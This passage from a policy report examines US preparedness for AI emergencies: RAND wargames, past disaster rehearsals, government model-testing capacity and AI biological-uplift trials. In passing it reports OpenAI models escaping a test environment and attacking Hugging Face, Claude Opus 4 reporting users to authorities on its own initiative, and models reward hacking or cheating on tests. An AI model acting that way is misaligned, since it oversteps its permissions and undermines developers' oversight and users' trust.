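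In general, this lower bound is 0.05^(1/*n*), where *n* is the number of runs. The formula gives the following results for the published exercises.

| Exercise | Runs | Lower bound if every run produces the same view |
|---|---|---|
| European exercises | 3 | 37% |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 47% |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | 61% |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | 74% |
| Economic and social disruption | 26 | 89% |

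RAND would need 59 unanimous runs to push the bound above 95%. The figures also overstate the strength of the evidence, because the groups were not a random sample. For Robot Insurgency, the team began with officials whose offices worked on AI policy, then added people from other national security agencies, people earlier invitees recommended, and policymakers who had already shown an interest in AI. The groups probably included few officials who think the subject is overblown. The team also made small changes to the scenario between runs.

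Repeating an exercise would not remove a bias in its scenario. In Two Moonshots, the company's claim to have built AGI is unverified, and the players conclude that the government needs a way to verify such claims. In the European exercises, the government has no trustworthy test of FlowGPT, and the officials ask for independent testing. These may be excellent recommendations, but the designers had made them hard to avoid. The players' disagreements are more informative, since nothing in Two Moonshots required them to split over China.

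Some researchers hope AI can make up for the shortage of senior players. *Snow Globe* (2025), an article in a CIA journal, presents a system in which language models play open-ended war games, including fully automated ones that researchers can run repeatedly. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) tried AI players in a border dispute between two nuclear powers. They value being able to vary the players' backgrounds and compare models, but warn that running one model a thousand times won't reveal its bias, "the butcher's thumb on the scale". To find a bias in a model, or in a human game with one design team, researchers have to compare it with something outside it.

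RAND's designers put a crisis in each of their 52 games, so the results cannot show how likely a crisis is in the real world, and running more of these games would not change that. Shenk and colleagues come close to overlooking this when they lead their report on the economic games with a warning that disruption from AGI could outpace every tool the government has. Players in nearly every game did warn that AGI could displace workers very fast, but their scenarios started from profound disruption.

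The games also can't show which policies work. RAND writes both turns beforehand, so players face much the same crisis a week later whatever they recommended in the first turn. If their decisions have no consequences, repeating a scenario can show only which policies are popular. Smith and colleagues nonetheless say they will judge which policies are best once they have run a scenario enough times.

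RAND could run a better test by giving a draft playbook to a randomly chosen half of the groups and checking whether they reached a decision sooner or overlooked fewer problems than the rest. Smith and colleagues plan to move in this direction, and in later runs may let players attribute an attack quickly or give them a prepared playbook to criticise. Even a well-run comparison would only measure how people perform in a meeting, while the outcome of a real crisis would also depend on whether anyone could carry out their decisions.

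### Two disasters that officials had rehearsed

American officials have twice rehearsed a disaster shortly before something like it happened. In July 2004 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gathered about 300 local, state and federal officials in Baton Rouge to plan for a fictional Hurricane Pam. In the scenario, the storm pushed water over the levees, flooded New Orleans and killed around 60,000 people. Hurricane Katrina hit the city 13 months later.

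Pam's designers correctly expected a flooded city, a mass evacuation, stranded residents and overwhelmed hospitals, but they got some important details wrong. In the exercise, water flowed over the levees, whereas in Katrina several floodwalls broke, some before the water reached the top. Katrina killed well over 1,000 people, far fewer than in the exercise, partly because many more residents left in time than the designers had assumed.

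Officials did use some of the work. Louisiana's medical staff sorted and treated evacuees at staging areas like those Pam's participants had planned, including one at Louisiana State University. But the written plan was still a draft when Katrina arrived, and FEMA had postponed follow-up sessions for lack of money. Everyone at Pam knew that many residents had no car. Yet the Senate committee that investigated Katrina found that the state transportation department, which had agreed to arrange transport for evacuees, had done nothing to prepare for it. Tens of thousands of people waited for days at the Superdome and the convention centre.

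Hurricane Ivan did more than the Pam exercise to help drivers escape Katrina. When Ivan threatened New Orleans in September 2004, the evacuation caused enormous traffic jams, and Louisiana then rewrote its plan for running outbound traffic on both sides of its highways. The new plan worked well in the evacuation for Katrina.

The second rehearsal, Crimson Contagion, ended in August 2019. The Department of Health and Human Services ran it with other federal agencies and 12 states. In the scenario, travellers brought a new influenza virus from China, and the planners projected 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the United States. According to a draft report from October 2019, which *The New York Times* published in March 2020, agencies were unsure who was in charge, states were confused about how to request supplies, and the country could not make enough masks and other protective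 equipment for itself.

All three problems recurred during COVID-19. Hospitals ran short of masks, states competed with one another for supplies, and in March 2020 FEMA took over coordination of the response from the health department. The exercise was a poorer guide to testing. The draft report's main findings were about money, leadership and supplies, but a faulty test kit from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention left officials unable to follow the early spread of the virus.

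Officials had only about three months between the draft report and the first confirmed American case, too little time to build a mask industry. Trump had signed an order to modernise flu vaccines in September 2019, which was reasonable after a flu exercise but of little help against a coronavirus. Officials' failure to decide who would lead the response is harder to excuse, because deciding would have taken almost no money.

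Neither case proves that rehearsal is useless, because nobody knows how the responses would have gone without the exercises. People also remember these two cases because the disasters came and the responses went badly. A city that rehearsed, fixed its plan and then coped would attract much less attention. The two cases do suggest that finding problems is easier than fixing them. In both, participants identified serious weaknesses, but the people with the money or authority to fix them left many unfixed.

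*Midway to Milliseconds*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes the same complaint about American military wargaming. It argues that games work only if organisers design them well, repeat them often and change doctrine in response, and that the armed forces now do none of these. That may be an advocate's exaggeration, but officials did fail to act on the results of Pam and Crimson Contagion.

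RAND's AI games are more prone to this failure than either of those exercises, because a think tank cannot give a federal agency a deadline. Officials may feel more responsible for results they helped produce. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and Cabinet, co-hosted a full-day AI exercise in spring 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Ontario. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes the findings as preliminary and calls for more detailed planning, so it is too early to say whether the government's involvement made a difference.

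### Who pays for the games

RAND pays for the AI games with income from operations and philanthropic gifts. Smith and colleagues list donors that include Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Several have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money. Many of its members rank an AI catastrophe among the world's most important problems.

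Critics say this money steers Washington's agenda towards remote dangers. Their best evidence is a December 2023 Politico report that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity, and that RAND had helped to draft Biden's AI order. ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future*, an interview with RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, from about the same time, put RAND's revenue at over $350 million a year. The gift was roughly 4% of that revenue, though probably a much larger share of RAND's funding for work on those two subjects. Matheny had earlier led technology and national security policy in the Biden White House.

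The dispute has since become more partisan. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom", and that critics call the attack a distraction from growing public concern about AI. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares AI safety experts to what it calls the censorship industry. It describes RAND as a partner of METR, a group that tests AI models, and objects that RAND gets more than half its funding from the federal government. That objection is hard to reconcile with the charge that philanthropists control RAND.

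*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes a more careful case about the groups that test AI models. It argues that many of them developed with funding from effective altruists, and that the same people move between these groups, the AI companies and the charities. One of its examples is Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy and now runs the evaluation group Guidelight. Longview is also on RAND's list of donors, though the paper is not about RAND's games.

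RAND says its donors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations", and repeats this in *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, which describes the unit that runs the games. The published reports contain no evidence that a donor changed a finding. But the statement doesn't cover the choice of subject, which donors can influence by funding one kind of research and not another. If philanthropists pay for games about AGI, researchers will hold them, and the after-action reports will list things the government lacks for dealing with AGI.

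The 26 economic games are some evidence against the charge of a narrow agenda, since job losses are a mainstream worry, though the games were still about AGI. RAND paid for them from its own funds, including unrestricted gifts.

Donors may also have an interest in AI companies doing well. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next wave of philanthropic money from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) depends on two stock-market listings. Stan puts the amount at $40 billion a year. A researcher who hoped for some of that money might hesitate to recommend measures that would sharply lower the companies' share prices. That bias would be the opposite of the one the administration complains about.

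Another institution, with different donors and sceptics among the participants, could test RAND's games by running Two Moonshots from the same script and comparing the resulting three lists with RAND's. Outsiders can't settle the matter by studying RAND's motives.

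## Why the government may need its own understanding of AI systems

In RAND's exercises, players in the United States and Europe had to rely on a company's account of its own AI model, and they wanted their governments to be able to check that account. This is part of state capacity, a government's ability to do what it sets out to do.

State capacity for AI emergencies has five main parts. The first is skilled staff who can design and run tests of a model and explain the results to a Cabinet secretary. The second is access to models before release, so that officials can prepare for a new danger before criminals have the same model. The third is computing power to run the tests. The fourth is secure facilities for some of the tests, because a foreign spy could steal a model's weights from a government laboratory as well as from a company. The fifth is classified knowledge that companies lack,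 such as the details of nuclear weapon design.

The government may need to build its own expertise in AI systems before a crisis, because officials will have to judge the danger quickly during one and can't hire experts or build secure laboratories overnight. Companies know most about their models but have interests of their own, and some tests depend on secrets that only the government holds. Sceptics can answer that officials should leave the testing to the companies, private evaluators, or contractors called in when needed.

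### Judging a danger quickly

The best recent example is the arrival in spring 2026 of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. Experts had warned for over a year that such a model was coming. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, the White House hastily set up an interagency task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. IFP adds that CISA, the agency that helps defend critical infrastructure, still had no access to the model weeks later.

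Mythos caught officials unprepared. But CISA's immediate problem was a lack of access, which the government could have fixed through an agreement, without hiring more scientists.

Officials who understand a model may also have little say in what happens to it. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and a related model, Fable. The department's own testing centre, now called CAISSI, seems to have tested the withdrawn model only days before. Yet Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that these tests had little apparent influence on the decision, which emerged from a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders. The argument for state capacity therefore also depends on decision-makers listening to the people who understand the model, and more money for the centre would not ensure that they do.

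### Leaving it to the companies

Companies can test a model at every stage of its training, and they know it better than anyone else. They also have good reasons to be careful, since a disaster could ruin them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both put stronger biological safeguards on recent models because their own safety policies required it.

CNAS argues that these incentives are too weak because the policies are voluntary and become more expensive to follow as models improve. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google agreed to report publicly on what its systems could do. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro about a year later, but took three weeks to publish even a brief description and more than a month to publish a fuller safety evaluation.

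Being open about its models can also hurt a company more than staying silent. Anthropic drew criticism when it disclosed that its model Claude Opus 4, if encouraged to take initiative, would often try to report a user's serious misconduct to the police or journalists. Other researchers then found that several competing models sometimes did the same. CNAS also cites a report that lawyers advised one frontier developer not to help the government assess chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because the results might expose it to lawsuits or regulation.

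According to IFP, competition leads companies to keep much of what they know secret, and the briefings officials get are infrequent and "sanitized". Company testing still has value, but officials need some way of checking the results, particularly when bad news would delay a product.

### Private evaluators and classified tests

Private evaluators could do some of that checking. Leading AI companies already work with them regularly, as Republican senator Ted Budd noted in a letter to the White House (Budd (2026)). These evaluators can pay staff more than the government can, and their directors don't lose their jobs when a president dislikes them. A draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, would build on this by having the federal centre license independent auditors. Frontier companies would have to hire one but wouldn't have to follow its advice.

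But these groups depend on companies for access and have no general duty to brief the National Security Council in an emergency. Secrecy also limits what they can test. To find out whether a model can help someone design a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which of its answers are correct, and the correct answers are classified. Anthropic has worked on such tests since early 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons.

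The need for classified knowledge is a weaker argument for government testing when the threat is hacking. Intelligence agencies know things about foreign hackers that companies don't, but private security firms employ many of the best people in the field, and testers can often confirm that a break-in worked without classified information. The argument therefore supports involving the government in some tests, but not having it control all of them.

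### Contractors on call

Contractors are the strongest alternative to a large government staff. The United States has 44 federally funded research and development centres, which outside organisations run for particular agencies. Their employees can see government data that ordinary contractors can't. The Commerce Department uses one, run by the nonprofit MITRE, for its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. Nearly all of the Energy Department's national laboratories are also such centres, so contractors' employees already do some of the government's most secret work.

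CNAS wants to use these centres but says they must not replace expertise inside government, because secrecy limits how much work can go outside. That is not a very good reason, since many of the centres' employees hold security clearances. A better reason is that someone in government has to know what to ask a contractor and be able to recognise a poor answer. A president may also want advice from a person who has no stake in winning another contract.

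That person needs a few expert colleagues, but not necessarily a large agency. CNAS's proposed budget for the testing centre also suggests this. The centre would employ 100 people, but about a third of its $59.2 million a year would go to contracts, grants, events and travel.

### How long it takes to build

The government struggles to hire AI experts because the people who can test a frontier model can usually also build one. According to CNAS, the best-paid job in NIST's AI evaluation budget for 2025 paid $164,000, while a job on OpenAI's evaluation team paid between $200,000 and $370,000, plus shares in the company. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) needed to attract talented people for temporary "tours of duty", which would take more money (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from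 more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*).

Secure computing may take longer to arrange than staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much larger version of the centre, called CAISI+. The paper cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough to test frontier models, far fewer than the 16,000 Meta used to train its Llama 3.1 405B model.

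Protecting those chips is the difficult part. Some tests require a full copy of the model's weights, and FAS wants a facility that has no connection to outside networks and could withstand an attack by a foreign state. It warns that neither existing data centres nor AI companies' own systems are that secure. Under its timetable, construction would begin after a year and the centre would reach full strength after at least 18 months. Until then, the staff could borrow classified computers from the Energy Department's laboratories.

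FAS also wants to use the centre in emergencies, when its director could warn the president directly about an AI threat and call an urgent meeting of the Principals or Deputies Committee. Officials could set up that reporting line far sooner than the facility itself, and it addresses the problem that the Mythos decision exposed.

Some of what the government builds will quickly become outdated. IFP seems optimistic in expecting that tests, once written, could run for many years before needing major updates. On one set of PhD-level science questions, OpenAI's best score rose from 36% in 2023 to 77% in 2024 and 85% in 2025. Once most models score near the top, a test can hardly distinguish a dangerous one from the rest. Staff who know how to write the next test will be useful for longer, provided they stay.

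### The voluntary testing agreements

The centre has had voluntary testing agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the new agreements a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. Transformer reported that the Commerce Department removed the details of these three agreements from its website later in May, without explanation.

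Under such an agreement, a developer gives the centre access to a model before release. The testers set it tasks, such as finding a flaw in software and writing a program to exploit it. They have to try different tools and instructions, because a poor setup can make a capable model look weak. They also have to read long records of the model's work to check whether it failed because the question was faulty, or succeeded by trying every possible answer. Testing can therefore establish that a model can do something, but not that it can't, because better testers might have got it to succeed.

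Developers also supply versions with reduced safeguards. A model that refuses every question about viruses would look harmless in an ordinary test, even if it were capable of helping someone make one. The centre can test it with weaker safeguards to learn what a thief could do with a stolen copy, or what a user could do after getting past the refusals. Emergency planners also need results from the normal version, which show how hard it is to get past the refusals.

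NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) says that tests CAISI ran with the UK AI Security Institute led both companies to improve their security. According to CNAS, the tests exposed weaknesses in the companies' defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

More recent evidence is less favourable to the American centre. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with none. This is only weak evidence about the quality of the American centre's work, because its testers may have reported problems privately. The British institute can't do the American centre's job for it, because it has no automatic right to American secrets.

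### The TRAINS Taskforce

The centre gets specialist help from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced the group in November 2024. The centre chairs it, and the other founding members were:

- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the department's chief AI office
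- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA
- the National Institutes of Health, the government's main medical research agency.

By May 2026, participants came from more than ten agencies. They develop new tests together, assess national security risks and carry out red-teaming. Their subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security, hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional weapons.

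TRAINS is a sensible answer to the problem of secrets, because the centre doesn't have to employ its own weapons designers. But membership figures are a poor guide to its strength, because NIST doesn't say whether an agency contributes, say, a team of ten or one person who attends a monthly meeting.

### Section 3 of the June 2026 order

Trump's June 2026 order created a second testing process that covers only hacking. Section 3 gave the Treasury secretary and the directors of the NSA and CISA 60 days to set it up. They had to create a classified benchmark (a standard set of tests) to measure models' cyber capabilities. After consulting other officials, the NSA director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model."

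The three agencies also had to design a voluntary framework, under which a developer can do three things:

1. Ask the government whether a model in development is a covered frontier model.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. Help the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

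The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, possibly well before the public does. If a company planned to give a model to several banks on March 31, the government could have it from March 1. Section 3 also rules out using any of this to create a compulsory licence, though critics doubt that the scheme is voluntary in practice. Section 2 covers the defence of federal networks and critical infrastructure.

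The law firm Ropes & Gray thinks it significant that the NSA, an intelligence agency, decides which models count, rather than a civilian body such as NIST. Companies may not know beforehand whether a model will pass the threshold, and foreign developers may hesitate to hand their models to an American spy agency. The obvious advantage is that the NSA has hackers, secure computers and classified knowledge that the Commerce Department's centre lacks.

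The new process also overlaps with the old one. The order mentions NIST's director only as someone the three agencies must consult. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Both processes are voluntary for companies.

### The centre's staff and budget

The centre is small for its duties. The AI Action Plan gave it 17 tasks, and it has since agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI before purchase. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes six "small" teams in Washington and San Francisco but gives no headcount. The teams work on agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment, and partnerships. None was hiring when NIST updated the page on September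 30, 2026.

Congress gave the centre $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brings its current funding to about $15 million. IFP estimates the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $15 million would pay for about 43 people if none of it were spent on computers, though other agencies can lend staff. The British institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer.

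| Budget or proposal | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Congress's appropriation, fiscal 2026 | $10 million |
| Current funding, including the loan | about $15 million |
| House bill on the centre | $20 million |
| IFP, limited version | $26 million |
| President's request, fiscal 2027 | $27 million |
| CNAS | $59.2 million |
| FAS | $67–155 million |
| IFP, fully equipped version | $84 million |
| UK AI Security Institute, fiscal 2026 | $88 million |

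The House science committee unanimously approved the House bill in June 2026. The bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million.

The estimates differ mainly because the proposed centres would do different things. IFP's limited version would run basic tests and set basic standards. Its $84 million version would also test more models more often and work closely with intelligence agencies. FAS adds a one-off $155–275 million to set up its centre, including the secure facility. The CNAS and IFP budgets don't list such a facility separately. Those cheaper plans would improve the government's knowledge without giving it a safe place to keep a dangerous model.

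IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to testing as Britain does, but a test costs roughly the same whoever pays for it, so budget share is a poor guide to what the United States should spend. The invented example from earlier, a $500 billion catastrophe with a 1% chance each year, is a better check. An $84 million centre would justify its cost by cutting the expected loss by about 1.7%. If the yearly chance were 0.1%, it would have to cut the loss by about 17%, which is a lot to expect of an office that mostly gives advice. But the centre has other uses, such as telling officials how far Chinese models lag behind American ones.

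Money won't help much if the leadership keeps changing. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as the centre's head. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained about this in a letter to the commerce secretary (Khanna (2026)). Three more senior officials were due to move to the White House in October.

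### What counts as a demonstrable risk

NIST says the centre will concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and there are good reasons to do so. The centre is small and must choose which risks to study, and this rule keeps its staff from spending years on dangers that may be imaginary. The rule also protects the centre from accusations that it regulates by speculation, which matters under an administration that dislikes regulation.

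The rule could seriously hinder contingency planning, which is meant to prepare for events that haven't happened yet. If "demonstrable" means that a danger must already have done harm, the centre will always be late. If it means that testers can show the danger in a laboratory, the centre can study almost anything that planners worry about, including AI systems that deceive their operators.

The centre's work fits the second meaning better. Its agent security team studies reward hacking, in which an AI system finds a way to score well without doing the task its developers intended, and the centre has written on its research blog about models that cheat on tests. The first meaning has also become less restrictive since July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Obernolte called the break-in a "loss of control" and cited it as a reason to strengthen the centre.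 In the autumn the centre published advice on preparing for incidents during the training and testing of AI. But its remit hasn't been reworded, and a future director could read it narrowly.

### Pressure from industry and from the White House

Some critics fear capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it is supposed to check. The centre is exposed to this risk because companies can stop cooperating whenever they like and because it recruits from the companies it tests. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. NIST has also told the centre to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments, which may make it awkward for the centre to announce that an American model is dangerous.

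The same features have innocent explanations. Few people outside the companies have the necessary skills, and a voluntary scheme can't work without good relations with the industry. OpenAI has called for a stronger centre, which could mean that it wants real scrutiny or that it expects a friendly relationship with the people doing it.

Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to the Energy, Defense or State Department, partly because the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth. IFP supports a foundation that would let companies and philanthropists pay for some of the centre's activities, such as fellowships. This could make matters worse, because even if donors never influenced a test, the centre would have one more reason not to offend them.

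So far, though, the White House has interfered more visibly than any company. Transformer attributes Burns's removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. Obernolte's bill would help protect the centre from both political and company pressure by writing it and its duties into law. This would make it harder for a president to abolish or ignore the centre, but companies could still withhold their models. CNAS therefore wants officials to prepare a plan for compulsory testing in case the voluntary system fails.

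### The instruction to stop publishing

On June 9, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, the centre was to pause publication while agencies carried out the new executive order, but would continue testing models and sharing results inside government. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. A White House spokeswoman responded with a general statement that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

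Senator Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on June 26, asking them to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He argued that its findings helped American researchers and warned businesses about unsafe Chinese models. The letter gives the *Journal*'s report political weight, but it relies on that report and so adds no independent evidence.

The centre's later publications show that any halt was partial or short. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 came out after the *Journal*'s report, since Z.ai released that model only on June 16. In July, the centre and the British institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. The centre then assessed GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

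All three of those models are Chinese, but the centre had rarely published on American models even before the instruction. NIST's list of the centre's publications shows no assessment devoted to an American model since the Biden administration. The instruction may still have kept some reports from appearing, but outsiders cannot tell how many.

The June instruction may also have changed what the centre's published reports cover. The centre's September 2025 evaluation found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. In August 2026 Khanna cited press reports that the centre had stopped publishing such findings, even though it was supposed to publish them "as appropriate" under the AI Action Plan. The June instruction could be the cause, but so could a change of priorities.

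If agencies still receive the assessment results, federal planners have lost little. Hospitals, state governments and outside researchers have lost more, because published assessments may be the only kind they can get.

### The unpublished framework

The administration has been more open about its refusal to publish the voluntary framework that section 3 required. On August 4, 2026, officials went through the finished document with invited companies, including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). The same day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would learn the details.

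The benchmark and the threshold are classified, but the framework isn't. According to The Next Web, a White House official said the administration would not "broadcast" documents to everyone merely because they were unclassified.

Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from leaks, and the fullest account is in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4. The framework covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, that have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either phrase. During the review, the government would keep models in high-security environments and log everyone who used them. Officials from several agencies would take part.

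The exclusion of open models is an important gap, because developers can't recall the weights after release and an early warning would therefore be especially useful. The centre's assessments of Chinese open models partly fill the gap, but they come after release.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were as close to public release as possible. Officials will test nearly the same product that users get, but they will have less warning and may never see a model that a company uses only internally. A review just before release also does nothing about accidents during testing, such as when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. In September, another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework has no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that models cause before release, and that even the companies involved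 were largely working from memory of what the document said.

Critics from different political camps object to the secrecy. The left-leaning AI Now Institute complains that only the companies under review know the rules. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) calls the scheme a black box and says it violates the rule of law. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy. Semafor also reported a worry in the industry that companies the White House didn't brief may stay out because they don't know what they would be agreeing to.

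The administration has a good case for keeping the benchmark secret. If developers knew the questions, they could train a model to do badly on them and avoid the review, and foreign governments would learn which abilities worry the NSA most. These reasons don't apply to the rest of the framework. Officials could publish who takes part, how they choose trusted partners and what happens to a model in government hands without revealing the test questions. A state emergency manager could then find out whether anyone would warn the local power company about a dangerous new model.

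Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, has sued the Treasury, the Commerce Department and two White House offices for the unclassified records (TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety*). It asked for a court order by September 30. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

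## AI-enabled biological weapons

Terrorists have seldom managed to make a biological weapon. In the 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and several years to work, but its attempts to use botulinum toxin failed. RAND (2024) attributed the failure to the cult's poor understanding of the bacterium that makes the toxin. Many biosecurity researchers fear that AI could give a similar group the understanding Aum lacked.

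Researchers test that fear by measuring uplift, which is how much AI adds to what a person can already do. Uplift depends on who is using the AI. A novice needs guidance through procedures that biologists already know. A trained biologist might use AI to work faster, or in place of a colleague from another field. A well-funded team might use specialised biological models to design an agent that doesn't exist in nature. The evidence is best for novices, because researchers can put them in a laboratory with a harmless virus and count how many succeed.

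### What AI could make easier

Language models mainly lower the knowledge barrier to building biological weapons. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, they can help people search the literature, reason through procedures and troubleshoot, and can replace some know-how that used to take decades to acquire. An attacker would still need equipment, biological materials, the manual skill to use them, and the intent to kill a great many people, which very few people have.

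An invented example shows how these barriers combine. Suppose a would-be attacker has a 20% chance of producing a sound plan, a 20% chance of getting the materials and a 5% chance of succeeding in the laboratory. If the three are independent, the attacker's overall chance of success is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.2%. If AI raises the chance of a sound plan to 80% and of laboratory success to 7%, the overall chance rises to about 1.1%. The attacker would still almost certainly fail, but each attempt would be more than five times as likely to succeed, even though AI had helped little with the laboratory work. Controls on materials would also prevent more harm, because halving the chance of getting materials would lower the overall chance of success by more than 0.5 percentage points instead of 0.1.

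### Trials with novices

RAND's 2024 study was an early attempt to measure how much language models help people plan biological attacks. Teams playing attackers planned an attack, some with a language model and some without, and RAND found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. The models dated from 2023, so the result is now mostly out of date.

Newer models greatly help novices with computer-based biology tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using the internet had also attempted four of the sets, and the novices with language models outperformed them on three.

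*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial so far of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. Active Site, a nonprofit in Massachusetts, ran the trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

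The main measure was how many participants completed three core tasks. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction) what would happen (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate.

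| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the three core tasks | 27% | 12% |
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Completed the task of growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The gap on the cell-growing task narrowly missed statistical significance, but the people with AI finished it about six days sooner. They also generally got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

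Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial this size would have had about a 36% chance of detecting it. When they pooled all five tasks after the fact, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a huge effect in mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

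### Why test scores didn't carry over

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). It seems odd that such a model helps so little with laboratory work.

One reason is that experts write the test questions. They know which details matter and use the right terms, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer. In the computer-based study, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities. Active Site's participants had similar trouble. Forty percent of those with AI never uploaded a photograph of their work to it, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Yet those who used AI most were no more successful at growing cells, so practice in prompting may not fully solve the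 problem.

The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through laboratory work and find hard to put into words. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found a different problem in the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. In one task, participants first had to choose materials, which they could do entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people with AI as choosing correctly, and only 12 of them went on to succeed, so hands-on skill looked like the obstacle. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked. The success rate among people with a workable plan was therefore 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

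Bad advice from the models caused many of those wrong choices, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could well find more uplift. But 17 of the 29 had a workable plan and still failed, so hands-on skill was also a barrier.

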